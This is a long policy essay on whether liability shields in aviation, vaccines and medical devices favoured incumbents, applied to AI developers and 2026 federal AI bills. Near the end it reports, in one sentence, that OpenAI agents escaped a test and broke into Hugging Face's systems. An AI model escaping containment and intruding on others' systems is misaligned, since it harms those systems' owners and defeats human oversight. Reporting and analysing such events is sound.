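The United States had a recession in 1980 and a deep one in 1981 and 1982. A recession alone can cut production sharply. American production fell by 59% between 2007 and 2010, when the Act was fully in force. The earlier fall was larger, though, and production kept falling for most of the decade that followed it, while the economy grew.

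Fuel prices are consistent with only part of the decline. General Aviation News (2012) described a survey of 1,200 pilots for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, which identified recessions and fuel costs as the main obstacles to growth. Oil prices rose sharply in 1979, just before the worst years. But they roughly halved in 1986, and production still fell from 1,495 aircraft that year to 1,085 in 1987.

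Taxes can explain even less of the early slump, because businesses could claim an investment tax credit for buying aircraft until Congress repealed it in 1986. The repeal may have deepened the slump after that.

The supply of used aircraft better explains the fall in sales. American manufacturers delivered about 134,000 airplanes in the 1970s, many of which could fly for another thirty years. A fleet of 200,000 aircraft that each last 40 years needs only 5,000 replacements a year, so sales of 17,000 could not have continued unless the fleet kept growing or most of the aircraft went abroad. Owners of fairly new aircraft could also put off buying for years, which would have pushed sales below 5,000 for a time. GAO says the new models offered few improvements in safety or technology, so owners had little reason to replace a used one.

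Liability probably mattered most at the end of the decline and in the recovery. Cessna had said it would resume piston production if Congress changed the law, and it restarted in 1996. Between then and GAO's 2001 report, it delivered 3,000 piston aircraft, roughly two fifths of the American total for that period. The strong economy of the 1990s and fractional ownership, in which several buyers share an aircraft, also helped. But fractional ownership mainly involved business jets, so it cannot explain why piston production nearly quadrupled.

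GAO's six experts rated the Act as the biggest reason for the recovery in manufacturing, though one of the six came from GAMA, which had a stake in the answer. Even if the Act caused the entire rise to 2,816 aircraft in 2000, that rise restored only 11% of the output lost since 1978. After inflation, the average new piston aircraft cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, partly because manufacturers were selling more advanced models.

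### The new company that overtook Cessna

Cirrus began as a maker of aircraft kits in the 1980s and delivered its first factory-built airplane, the SR20, in 1999. It had no old fleet of factory-built aircraft, so the Act at first gave it only a small saving on future claims. The Act also brought back its strongest competitor. But a known end date for each aircraft's liability may have made investors more willing to fund a new manufacturer.

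In 2005 Cessna delivered 822 piston aircraft and Cirrus delivered 600. Cirrus overtook Cessna in 2013, and in 2025 it delivered 691, compared with 311 for Cessna and 230 for Piper. Cirrus sold a newer design with a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

The market is now very concentrated. Cirrus made about 54% of American piston aircraft in 2025, Cessna's parent company Textron 25% and Piper 18%, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 3,800. But protecting the old manufacturers did not entrench them, since Cirrus entered the market after the Act.

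Starting with no liability for older aircraft did not guarantee a manufacturer's success. Adam, Columbia, Liberty, Quartz Mountain, Symphony and Tiger all delivered piston aircraft between 2005 and 2008, but none of them delivered any after 2011. Cessna took over Columbia's designs. The recession that began in late 2007 sharply reduced sales of piston aircraft, and a small manufacturer with one or two models had little else to sell.

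Over time, a successful entrant also becomes exposed to suits over aircraft it sold years earlier. Cirrus delivered 2,031 piston aircraft from 2005 to 2007, all now more than 18 years old. The Act once mainly helped Cirrus's older rivals, but it now protects Cirrus from most suits over those aircraft.

### Aircraft that people build at home

While factories were closing, many pilots built their own aircraft from kits. According to GAO, kit airplanes accounted for more new single-engine registrations from 1989 to 1992 than traditional manufacturers' aircraft. Nelson and Drews found that the high price of factory aircraft had increased sales of home-built ones, which have more accidents and deaths. AVweb's opinion article *Legal Eagles* argues that innovation moved to home-built aircraft because they were outside the usual pattern of lawsuits.

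The buyer of a kit becomes the aircraft's legal builder. Under FAA rules, amateurs must do more than half of the fabrication and assembly themselves, for education or recreation. The FAA or someone it has authorized inspects the finished aircraft and issues an experimental certificate. The first flights must stay away from crowded areas.

Under this arrangement, victims can still sue suppliers over a defective part or bad instructions. In 1997 the singer John Denver died in a home-built aircraft he had recently bought. Its builder had put the fuel valve's handle behind the pilot's shoulder, contrary to the designer's plans, and federal investigators counted that decision among the causes. Denver's family sued companies that had made and sold the valve, and the companies settled.

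Like the home builder, someone who alters an open-weight model starts with another company's product and makes the final version themselves, possibly in a way the designer warned against. The EU's revised product liability directive already treats some people who alter AI models as manufacturers.

The comparison is weak in other respects. A home builder does most of the work of building the aircraft, whereas removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the effort that went into training it. If the FAA's rule applied to AI, almost nobody who fine-tuned a model would count as its developer. Home builders also have to register their aircraft, which makes them easy to find, and they usually fly in what they build. A person who removes a model's safeguards can stay anonymous and expose strangers to the danger without sharing it.

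Kit aircraft also show that a legal boundary can shift production toward less safe products. If a law made developers liable for finished AI systems but not for components, some might sell the components and let customers assemble them.

### AI developers with a tail

Among AI developers, those that have published the weights of powerful models are the most clearly exposed to claims over old products, because old copies can stay in use. Meta has released Llama models since 2023, and Google, OpenAI, Mistral and several Chinese developers have also published weights. A startup that releases its first model next year will have no old models, so a law that ended claims over them would save it nothing at first.

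Closed developers can withdraw an old Claude or ChatGPT model, but software it wrote may stay in use for decades, and a flaw in that software could cause harm long afterward. Tracing the flaw to the model would be difficult, and the company that reviewed and installed the software would be a more obvious defendant. Past training can also lead to claims years later. Anthropic's settlement with authors covered books it had copied in earlier years, a liability that a new developer with properly licensed data would not have.

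An 18-year limit would protect no frontier developer today. Even GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019, would not qualify until 2037. A three-year limit would already cover Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's first model, both released in 2023. It would help both companies, though Meta is much larger and has far more assets to protect.

For now, AI developers probably face less liability for old models than aircraft makers faced for old airplanes. A forty-year-old airplane can kill its passengers as easily as a new one, but a criminal looking for a capable model would rarely choose one from 2023. This liability will grow if developers publish models that remain dangerous after better ones appear.

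The Act's details would cause problems in an AI law. According to AVweb, a federal appeals court ruled that a flight manual counts as part of an aircraft, so a revised manual can start a new 18-year period. If the same applied to AI, a developer that issued a safety update for an old model might extend its own liability, and it could avoid that risk by not updating the model.

The exception for people who were not aboard would matter even more. Most aviation victims are pilots and passengers, so manufacturers keep most of their protection despite the exception. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never used the model. If lawmakers copied the exception, developers would get almost no protection from the largest claims. If they left it out, those victims would lose a right that people on the ground still have against aircraft makers.

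## Vaccines, medicines and medical devices

Makers of childhood vaccines and high-risk medical devices need costly government approval in the United States, and the law protects them from many lawsuits. Critics of AI safe harbors fear that the same combination would leave only the largest developers in business. Few companies make vaccines for the American market, but many of those that left did so before Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986. High fixed costs and price competition explain the small number of companies better than legal protection does. In medical implants, fear of liability drove away the suppliers that inventors depended on, and invention fell until after Congress protected those suppliers.

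### The Vaccine Act of 1986

In the early 1980s, parents in the United States sued the makers of DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), claiming it had caused brain damage in their children. Between 1980 and 1984, suits against three makers rose from 4 to 73, and the average claim from $10.8 million to $46.5 million (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023, *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*). By 1986 the United States had two makers of DTP, one of the polio vaccine and one of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR).

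Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. Anyone who believes that a covered vaccine injured them must first apply to a federal fund, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Officials called special masters decide these claims, and a tax on vaccines pays for the awards (Reiss, 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*). The fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering.

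People who reject the fund's decision can still sue the maker, but the Act blocks suits over side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act bars every claim that a safer design would have prevented the injury. A maker can still be held liable for contaminating a batch.

From 1988 to 1992 the tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP, $4.44 on MMR and 29 cents on oral polio vaccine. Since 1997 it has been 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Like the government's original fee for covering reactors, the tax doesn't favor large companies, and it isn't lower for unusually safe products.

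### Counting the makers

Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, report that the United States had 26 licensed vaccine makers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. By then five companies made almost all routine childhood vaccines, and five of the eight recommended vaccines had only one supplier. The paper also uses a century of license records to count 45 organizations that had held a license at some time, including universities and government laboratories, of which 18 remained in 2003. Inactive licenses may explain part of the difference between the 2002 and 2003 totals.

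Neither count includes a total for 1986, but Danzon and Pereira name eight makers that gave up vaccines completely and the years they left. Five left before the Act: Miles in 1970, Dow Chemical in 1978, Pfizer and the Texas health department in 1979, and Parke-Davis in 1981. Three left after it: Eli Lilly in 1988, Wellcome in 1994 and Parkedale in 2001.

The surge in DTP suits came too late to explain most of the early exits. Danzon and Pereira suggest that a shortage of liability insurance in the mid-1970s may have contributed. Exits became less frequent after 1986, as supporters of the Act would expect, but by then fewer companies also remained in the market.

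### Why so few remained

A vaccine plant is expensive to build and run, but each additional dose costs little. About 4 million children are born in the United States each year, so a vaccine given once to each child sells about 4 million doses a year. If a plant costs $60 million a year and each dose costs another $2, a single maker breaks even at $17 a dose. Two makers that split the market equally would each have to charge $32 to break even.

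Two competing vaccine makers are unlikely to get the $32 a dose they each need to break even. Once both have paid for their plants, each is better off winning an order at any price above $2 than losing it, so they undercut each other until one leaves. If liability added $3 to the cost of each dose, the break-even price would be $20 for a single maker and $35 for two makers sharing the market. Removing that cost makes the vaccine cheaper, but the market still has room for only one maker.

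Danzon and Pereira tested this account on 241 vaccine licenses granted between 1901 and 2003, of which companies gave up 179. They estimated that each rival selling exactly the same vaccine raised by about 3% the chance that a maker would withdraw its product in a given year. A vaccine with no rival was less than half as likely to be withdrawn as one with competitors.

Coverage by the 1986 fund had no statistically significant effect on withdrawals. This does not prove the protection was useless, because the fund covered few vaccines and Congress had chosen ones whose makers were already in trouble.

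Danzon and Pereira found that neither purchases by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) nor the price it paid had a significant effect on vaccine withdrawals, although government purchasing is the usual explanation for the shortage of makers. This may be because government programs lower the price but raise the number of doses sold. The CDC buys about half of all childhood vaccines, and before 1993 it gave each contract entirely to the lowest bidder. In 1987 it paid 75% less than list price on average. A government recommendation that all children receive a vaccine cut the chance of withdrawal by 60%.

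The effect of approval costs is harder to separate from that of liability. Congress toughened drug regulation in 1962. In 1966 an influential legal guide endorsed strict liability for defective products, and the CDC began buying vaccines. Withdrawals became much more common afterward, but the three changes came too close together to tell from the data which mattered most.

Evidence from other countries suggests that regulation helped limit the number of vaccine suppliers in the United States. For several vaccines, the United States had fewer suppliers than Canada, France, Portugal or the United Kingdom, although all four are smaller markets. Some companies that sold vaccines in those countries had never sold them in the United States. Danzon and Pereira think the cost of US approval, together with uncertain prices and sales, deterred them.

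The cost of compliance can drive suppliers out of a market, as it did with influenza vaccine in the United States. Four companies supplied the country in 1999. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered Parkedale to stop production because of poor manufacturing standards, the company wrote off about $45 million and left instead of paying to upgrade. Wyeth was fined $30 million over violations and left in 2002, leaving two makers of the injected vaccine. Public agencies bought less than 20% of the supply, so low government prices did not cause these exits.

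The federal compensation fund did not cover influenza vaccine until 2005, so companies that left the market before then did so without its protection. The number of suppliers grew from three in 2004 to five in 2010. Liability protection may have helped, but over the same period the government also paid companies to expand production and recommended the vaccine to about 100 million more people.

Frontier AI has a similar cost structure, since training a model costs far more than producing each answer. But demand for AI is growing much faster than the number of births, and customers have more reason to want different models than different versions of the same vaccine. A liability shield alone is therefore less likely to leave AI with one supplier per product, although it wouldn't remove the fixed costs that keep the number of suppliers small.

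### More investment without more firms

A liability shield can encourage existing companies to invest without bringing in new ones. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 fund, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, would pay for flu shots.

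She counted new clinical trials from 1983 to 1999 and compared the affected diseases with 26 others. This comparison removes the effect of any general growth in vaccine research if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year for each affected disease, about 2.5 times the earlier average of half a trial a year. After seven years, they also added 0.3 to 0.4 newly approved vaccines a year for each disease.

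Those estimates combine the effects of the liability policy and two policies that increased demand. The raw averages for each vaccine look less favorable to the 1986 fund.

| Vaccine | Policy | New trials a year, 1983–1986 | New trials a year, 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | 1986 fund | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 1986 fund | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | 1986 fund | 0.5 | 0.75 |
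| MMR | 1986 fund | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hepatitis B | Recommendation for all infants | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Influenza | Medicare coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Average of 26 other diseases | None of the three | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Two of the four vaccine groups in the fund barely changed. The gains in the other two probably overlap, because Finkelstein generally counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease, and companies often combine pertussis vaccine with diphtheria and tetanus.

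Established firms ran almost all of the additional trials in the first three years. After seven years, companies with no vaccine on the market accounted for more of the increase. Finkelstein suggests that established firms could revive shelved projects, while newer firms needed time to raise money or finish earlier research. She found no clear increase in patents or animal trials, which come before human trials.

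This is modest evidence that a shield can eventually help entrants, but a company that starts a trial may never sell a vaccine. Manufacturing remained much more concentrated than development. Finkelstein also thought much of the research prompted by the fund was wasteful, because companies were trying to take sales from vaccines that already worked well.

Kim and colleagues later studied the 1986 Act separately from policies that raised demand. They compared vaccines that the Act covered with vaccines that it did not, using data from 1980 to 1995. The Act added about 4 million doses a year for each covered vaccine, while expanded Medicare coverage added as many as 20 million for each vaccine it affected. Medicare coverage also led to about three more clinical trials a year. The Act's overall effect on trials was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

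When Kim and colleagues split the sample, they found that the Act increased trials only for vaccines with a single maker. They argue that a monopolist keeps more of what it saves on liability, while competing companies pass much of it on to buyers. If they are right, a liability shield most strongly encourages investment by a company that already has a monopoly. However, the result is based on only four covered vaccines, and Kim and colleagues do not explain which companies entered or left the market.

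### The PREP Act and COVID-19

Congress created a broader shield in 2005 with the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act. When the health secretary issues an emergency declaration, companies that make or distribute the vaccines, drugs and devices it covers become immune from nearly all injury suits. Victims can sue only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and they need clear and convincing evidence.

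People injured by COVID-19 vaccines apply to a separate federal program because, as CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court* explains, those vaccines are not part of the older system. That program has paid very few applicants.

The immunity was worth a great deal to a small company. If 200 million people had received its vaccine and one in 100,000 had won $1 million in court, the company would have owed $2 billion. Moderna, which had never sold a product before the pandemic, had about $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2019. A large drug company could have survived the same claims. Moderna also got this protection without paying for any certification beyond the authorization it needed to sell its vaccine.

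Liability immunity did not reserve the U.S. COVID-19 vaccine market for established vaccine makers. The two main vaccines came from Moderna and from BioNTech, a German company working with Pfizer. Neither Moderna nor BioNTech had an approved product before then. Merck, the country's longtime maker of the MMR vaccine, had the same immunity but gave up on its COVID-19 vaccines in January 2021.

It is much less clear that the liability shield brought the newcomers in. Governments also used "push" and "pull" contracts to speed up production (Bown, 2023). Push contracts pay for development or factories in advance, while pull contracts pay a company for delivering a product. Through its vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, the US government committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine development and first 100 million doses. It agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for their first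 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine.

The companies also had a new technology, messenger RNA, and a faster route to market through emergency authorization. Moderna might have refused to sell without immunity from liability, but that immunity would not have funded its trials or guaranteed it a customer.

### Devices that win protection through approval

American device law ties liability protection more closely to the cost of approval. Under a 1976 law, most of the riskiest devices need full approval, which requires the maker to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Many others need only clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

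In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it reached the opposite result for a fully approved device. A doctor had inflated a catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure on its label, and the catheter burst. The Court ruled that states could not demand a design or label different from the one the FDA had approved, so Riegel's widow could not recover damages on those grounds. Patients can still sue if a maker broke FDA rules.

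The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for full approval and 20 hours on one for clearance. In 2005 the agency fully approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148, so most new devices reach the market without the stronger protection.

In a 2010 survey by the device entrepreneur Josh Makower and colleagues, companies put the average cost of developing a fully approved device at $94 million and a cleared one at $31 million. The companies had an interest in making regulation look expensive, and riskier devices would cost more to develop under any rules. Still, a startup with $50 million could afford to develop the average cleared device but not the average approved one, and it would have to sell the cleared device without the liability protection that comes with approval.

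This differs from the optional safe harbors proposed for AI because a device's risk and novelty largely determine its regulatory route. A company can't seek full approval for a bandage just to avoid lawsuits. A startup whose invention needs full approval must pay for it whether or not the protection is worth the money.

The economist Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about seven months longer than later applicants. Small firms were less likely to be first. Published FDA guidelines shortened the wait considerably, which suggests that some of the burden came from not knowing what the agency required. Her study concerns approval and does not isolate the effect of *Riegel*. Researchers could measure that effect by comparing small firms' entry into approved and cleared device types before and after 2008.

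Costly approval does not always protect a drug maker from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a musician who had lost part of her arm to recover damages over a drug's warning label, even though the FDA had approved the label. Two years later, the Court barred similar suits against makers of generic drugs because the law requires them to use the same label as the original drug. Generic makers therefore have more protection from these suits than the original company, even though they pay far less for approval.

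### When DuPont stopped selling to implant makers

For implants, the more important liability problem involved suppliers. In the 1980s, the leading American maker of jaw implants was Vitek, a small company that bought plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke apart and damaged patients' bones, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990.

Patients then sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses took part in 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost over $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's plastic, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

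Around the same time, patients sued the suppliers of silicone for breast implants. DuPont stopped selling material for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that kept selling required customers to cover their legal losses and prove they had the money to do so.

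Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of charging more. Suppose the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of plastic is $1, and demand falls steadily as the price rises from zero to $1. If production costs nothing and the supplier expects liability of L dollars per unit, its profit at price p is proportional to:

(p − L) × (1 − p)

The best price is (1 + L) ÷ 2, where L is expected liability in dollars. With no liability, the price is 50 cents, and half of the potential customers buy. With expected liability of 40 cents, the price rises to 70 cents and only 30% buy. Once expected liability reaches $1, no customer will pay enough to cover it, and the supplier stops selling to implant makers. It can still sell the same plastic to carmakers and clothing companies, so it loses little.

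To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where bad publicity or direct lawsuits could have reduced demand. After 1990, each narrow category of implant technology had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 otherwise expected, a fall of about 36%.

Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the paper's preferred estimate. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had easier access to suppliers outside the United States. Both groups faced similar demand and liability when they sold implants in America, so the difference supports the explanation that lost supplies reduced invention. DuPont's own research on the affected plastics did not decline.

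Patenting fell among implant inventors of every size, but it fell less for the six companies with the most device patents. Large companies could promise to pay a supplier's legal costs and had better access to foreign suppliers. This is some of the clearest evidence that unlimited liability can favor incumbents, although it measures patents rather than sales or market shares.

Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that when patients sued a leading device company, it and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products, but their patenting didn't slow. Those companies could wait for the lawsuits to pass and keep doing research, which is harder without a supply of materials.

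In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects a supplier that takes no part in designing, testing or making an implant, as long as its material is not defective. Courts can dismiss the supplier before it has paid for years of litigation. Suppliers invoked the law five times in its first 18 years and won every time.

Implant patenting began to recover soon after the law passed, and within four or five years the gap between it and patenting of other devices had returned to its pre-1990 level. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered stronger contracts, and the statistical difference between the periods before and after the law was weak. Patenting never rose above its old path to make up for the missing years, so some inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

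### Is an AI model like a supply of plastic?

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. A frontier developer sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses in many industries. If a startup uses the model to recommend drug doses and goes bankrupt after a disaster, patients have good reason to sue the developer, which has far more money.

The developer's incentives depend on how much it earns from risky customers. DuPont spent about $4 million a year defending itself over a product that had brought in almost nothing. If an AI developer earned $1 million a year in profit from medical startups and expected the same legal costs, it would have to raise its price sharply or refuse to serve them. If it earned $200 million, it would keep selling. It could also ask for an indemnity, as the remaining plastic suppliers did and as Anthropic already does in its terms.

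A model also contributes much more to the finished product than a piece of plastic does. DuPont's material met its specifications, and Vitek chose an unsuitable use for it. In the medical example, the model itself might produce the fatal dose, which looks more like a defect. A developer that adapts its model for the startup's product would also be helping to design that product. A law copied from the 1998 Act would probably protect neither developer. It would most help a developer that sold ordinary access to a sound model to a customer who then removed a necessary check or ignored the developer's instructions.

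A closed developer can also monitor how customers use its model, so it is more reasonable to expect some care from it than from DuPont, which couldn't monitor how surgeons used its plastic. DuPont did not make implants, but a developer that cuts off medical startups could sell its own medical product, so its withdrawal might remove competitors as well as legal risk.

Startups might replace a model more easily than implant makers replaced their plastic, since implant makers sometimes had no alternative supplier. Startups could switch to another developer's model or run an open-weight one, although a medical product might need expensive testing after the change.

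A shield modeled on the 1998 Act could therefore keep models available to small companies in medicine and other risky fields, even though the suppliers it protected would be among the richest companies in the world. It would help a startup training its own frontier model less, because the startup would still have to pay for computing.

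## Who has lobbied for protection, and what that shows

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that AI laboratories wanted the government to shield them from liability, but the best-known request that month was for a waiver from antitrust law. None of the four main federal proposals is known to cap what a developer owes its victims. The largest companies do lobby for rules that suit them, but much of what they have sought would protect them from government more than it would burden smaller rivals.

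### The capture argument

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give established firms things they can't easily get for themselves, such as limits on new competitors. One of his examples was the federal board that controlled airline routes, which had not approved a new major airline since 1938.

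Stigler also looked at the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so lobbying was not the whole explanation.

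The theory depends on who has a reason to organize. If a rule gives five companies $400 million each and costs 100 million customers $20 each, every company will hire lobbyists and hardly any customer will. Startups that don't exist yet can't lobby. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors private governance of AI, adds that large companies have already paid the fixed costs of organizing politically.

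It also applies Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Bans on Sunday alcohol sales pleased both Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who could sell alcohol that day without competition from legal sellers. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and the largest developers the bootleggers, and the theory can hold even if both groups are sincere.

Four questions turn the theory into a rough test of a liability shield:

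- Who asked for it?
- Which developers can qualify?
- Who pays for compliance, and how much relative to their size?
- Do smaller rivals object?

Regulatory capture is most plausible when incumbents ask for protection that only they can get and smaller rivals oppose it. Illinois SB 3444 fits this pattern only partly. OpenAI supported the bill and small developers could not qualify for its protection, but compliance was cheap and Anthropic, another incumbent, opposed it.

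### The antitrust waiver

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that agree to delay their products could be breaking it. The waiver would have protected the companies' talks with each other, without reducing the amount a person injured by one of Anthropic's models could sue for.

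The waiver might still have affected competition. If the companies used it only to warn each other about a dangerous flaw, entrants would lose little. An agreement to delay new models by six months would give entrants time to catch up. An agreement on a testing standard that cost $20 million a year to meet could hurt entrants badly if customers or lawmakers came to expect every developer to meet it.

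On September 15, Bessent warned the House Financial Services Committee against exempting AI companies from liability and said the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." According to Wright, Bessent also thought the waiver could lead to regulatory capture, so the two requests became hard to separate.

On September 21, Bessent told CNBC that the laboratories had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and asked for a "liability shield." *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) cites no document in which a laboratory made that request. The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave it as the upper end of his own estimate.

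Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, addressed only antitrust. He said, as a personal view, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when leading AI companies ask for an antitrust waiver. The commission enforces antitrust law, so the waiver would have limited its own work. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, accused the companies of using fear of catastrophe to justify a cartel.

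David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his science council, objected to the bargain he saw in Amodei's essay. He wrote that it would "look like blackmail" if companies demanded their preferred rules before they would slow down. Eastland reports that Sacks and Bessent argue existing liability law would work better than new rules.

That position is easier on the incumbents than it sounds. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. If courts rarely make developers pay, developers lose little by going without a shield, and they also avoid new rules.

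The incumbents also disagreed about the waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said he did not think a waiver was currently necessary. OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. President Trump rejected the essay outright.

### Have laboratories asked for federal liability protection?

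The strongest public evidence predates the September dispute. In March 2025, in proposals for White House AI policy, OpenAI suggested that developers that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI was asking for federal protection, but the only kind it spelled out was preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. It later supported SB 3444, one state's bill on immunity from victims' lawsuits, but withdrew that support.

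Bessent had some reason to suspect that a laboratory would like protection, but the public record does not support his account of what the laboratories asked for in September. He may have known about private conversations. Companies also circulate unpublished proposals, and the public learned the details of Anthropic's draft bill only because Politico obtained it, so the lack of a public request is weak evidence that nobody asked privately.

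### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on July 23, 2026. The bill sets duties for three sizes of developer. Its revenue and spending thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
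| Large frontier | Also more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Also more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending | Pay a licensed verifier to assess its safety, with reports at least every six months |

Spending is a better measure of a developer's resources than revenue, which Illinois uses for its threshold. A company that barely counts as large might take in $17 million a year, so a $20 million audit would exceed its revenue. But it would also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would add about 6% to its spending. A very large developer spends at least $3.3 billion a year, so an assessment at the same price would add 0.6% or less. The startup Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million, so it could not have spent $1 billion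 of its own money and would be exempt from the audit.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects entrants as computing gets cheaper, because officials could exempt models that no longer pose a catastrophic risk.

One definition in the bill could still catch small companies. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together, so a startup that fine-tunes someone else's very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer. The startup could argue that it never trained the original. If it lost that argument, it would have to publish reports on its models and could face the same maximum penalty as a giant company, which is $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

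Open-weight developers would also find one part of the bill hard to comply with. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and by default the order would extend to modified versions. An open-weight developer could stop distributing new copies, but the order would not bind people who already had copies unless they knew about the order and were working with the developer.

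The bill gives immunity to verifiers but no liability cap or safe harbor to developers. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed verifier had assessed it, victims could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, which shields makers of emergency vaccines.

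Immunity should make verification cheaper, since verifiers would need less insurance, and it could help small verifiers enter the market. It would also leave victims with only the developer to sue and give verifiers less reason to be thorough, though the government could still revoke their licenses.

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, welcomed the bill. It says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier laboratories. But it had hoped to become a certifier in California, and it would benefit from the immunity if it sought a federal license, so developers are not the only ones who could gain from the law.

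### When overriding state law becomes a shield

A federal law can protect developers without mentioning damages, by overriding the state law that victims rely on. In 2025 a critique published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that a proposed federal provision would block product liability and wrongful-death suits over AI systems, because courts can treat such suits as a form of regulation. In *Riegel*, a medical device case, the Supreme Court similarly counted the duties that juries enforce as state "requirements."

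The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would override much of the frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois. If victims then argued that a developer was negligent because it had never hired an outside tester, the developer could answer that a verdict against it would amount to a state audit requirement.

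The victims would probably win that argument, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. But the June discussion draft that preceded the bill would have explicitly preserved "remedies available under the common law, including product liability claims," according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The July bill's section on state law contains no such sentence. The bill also omits the draft's three-year limit on preemption.

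The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The bill was still before Congress in late October.

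### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, after the company circulated it to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would require outside evaluators and override similar state laws. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

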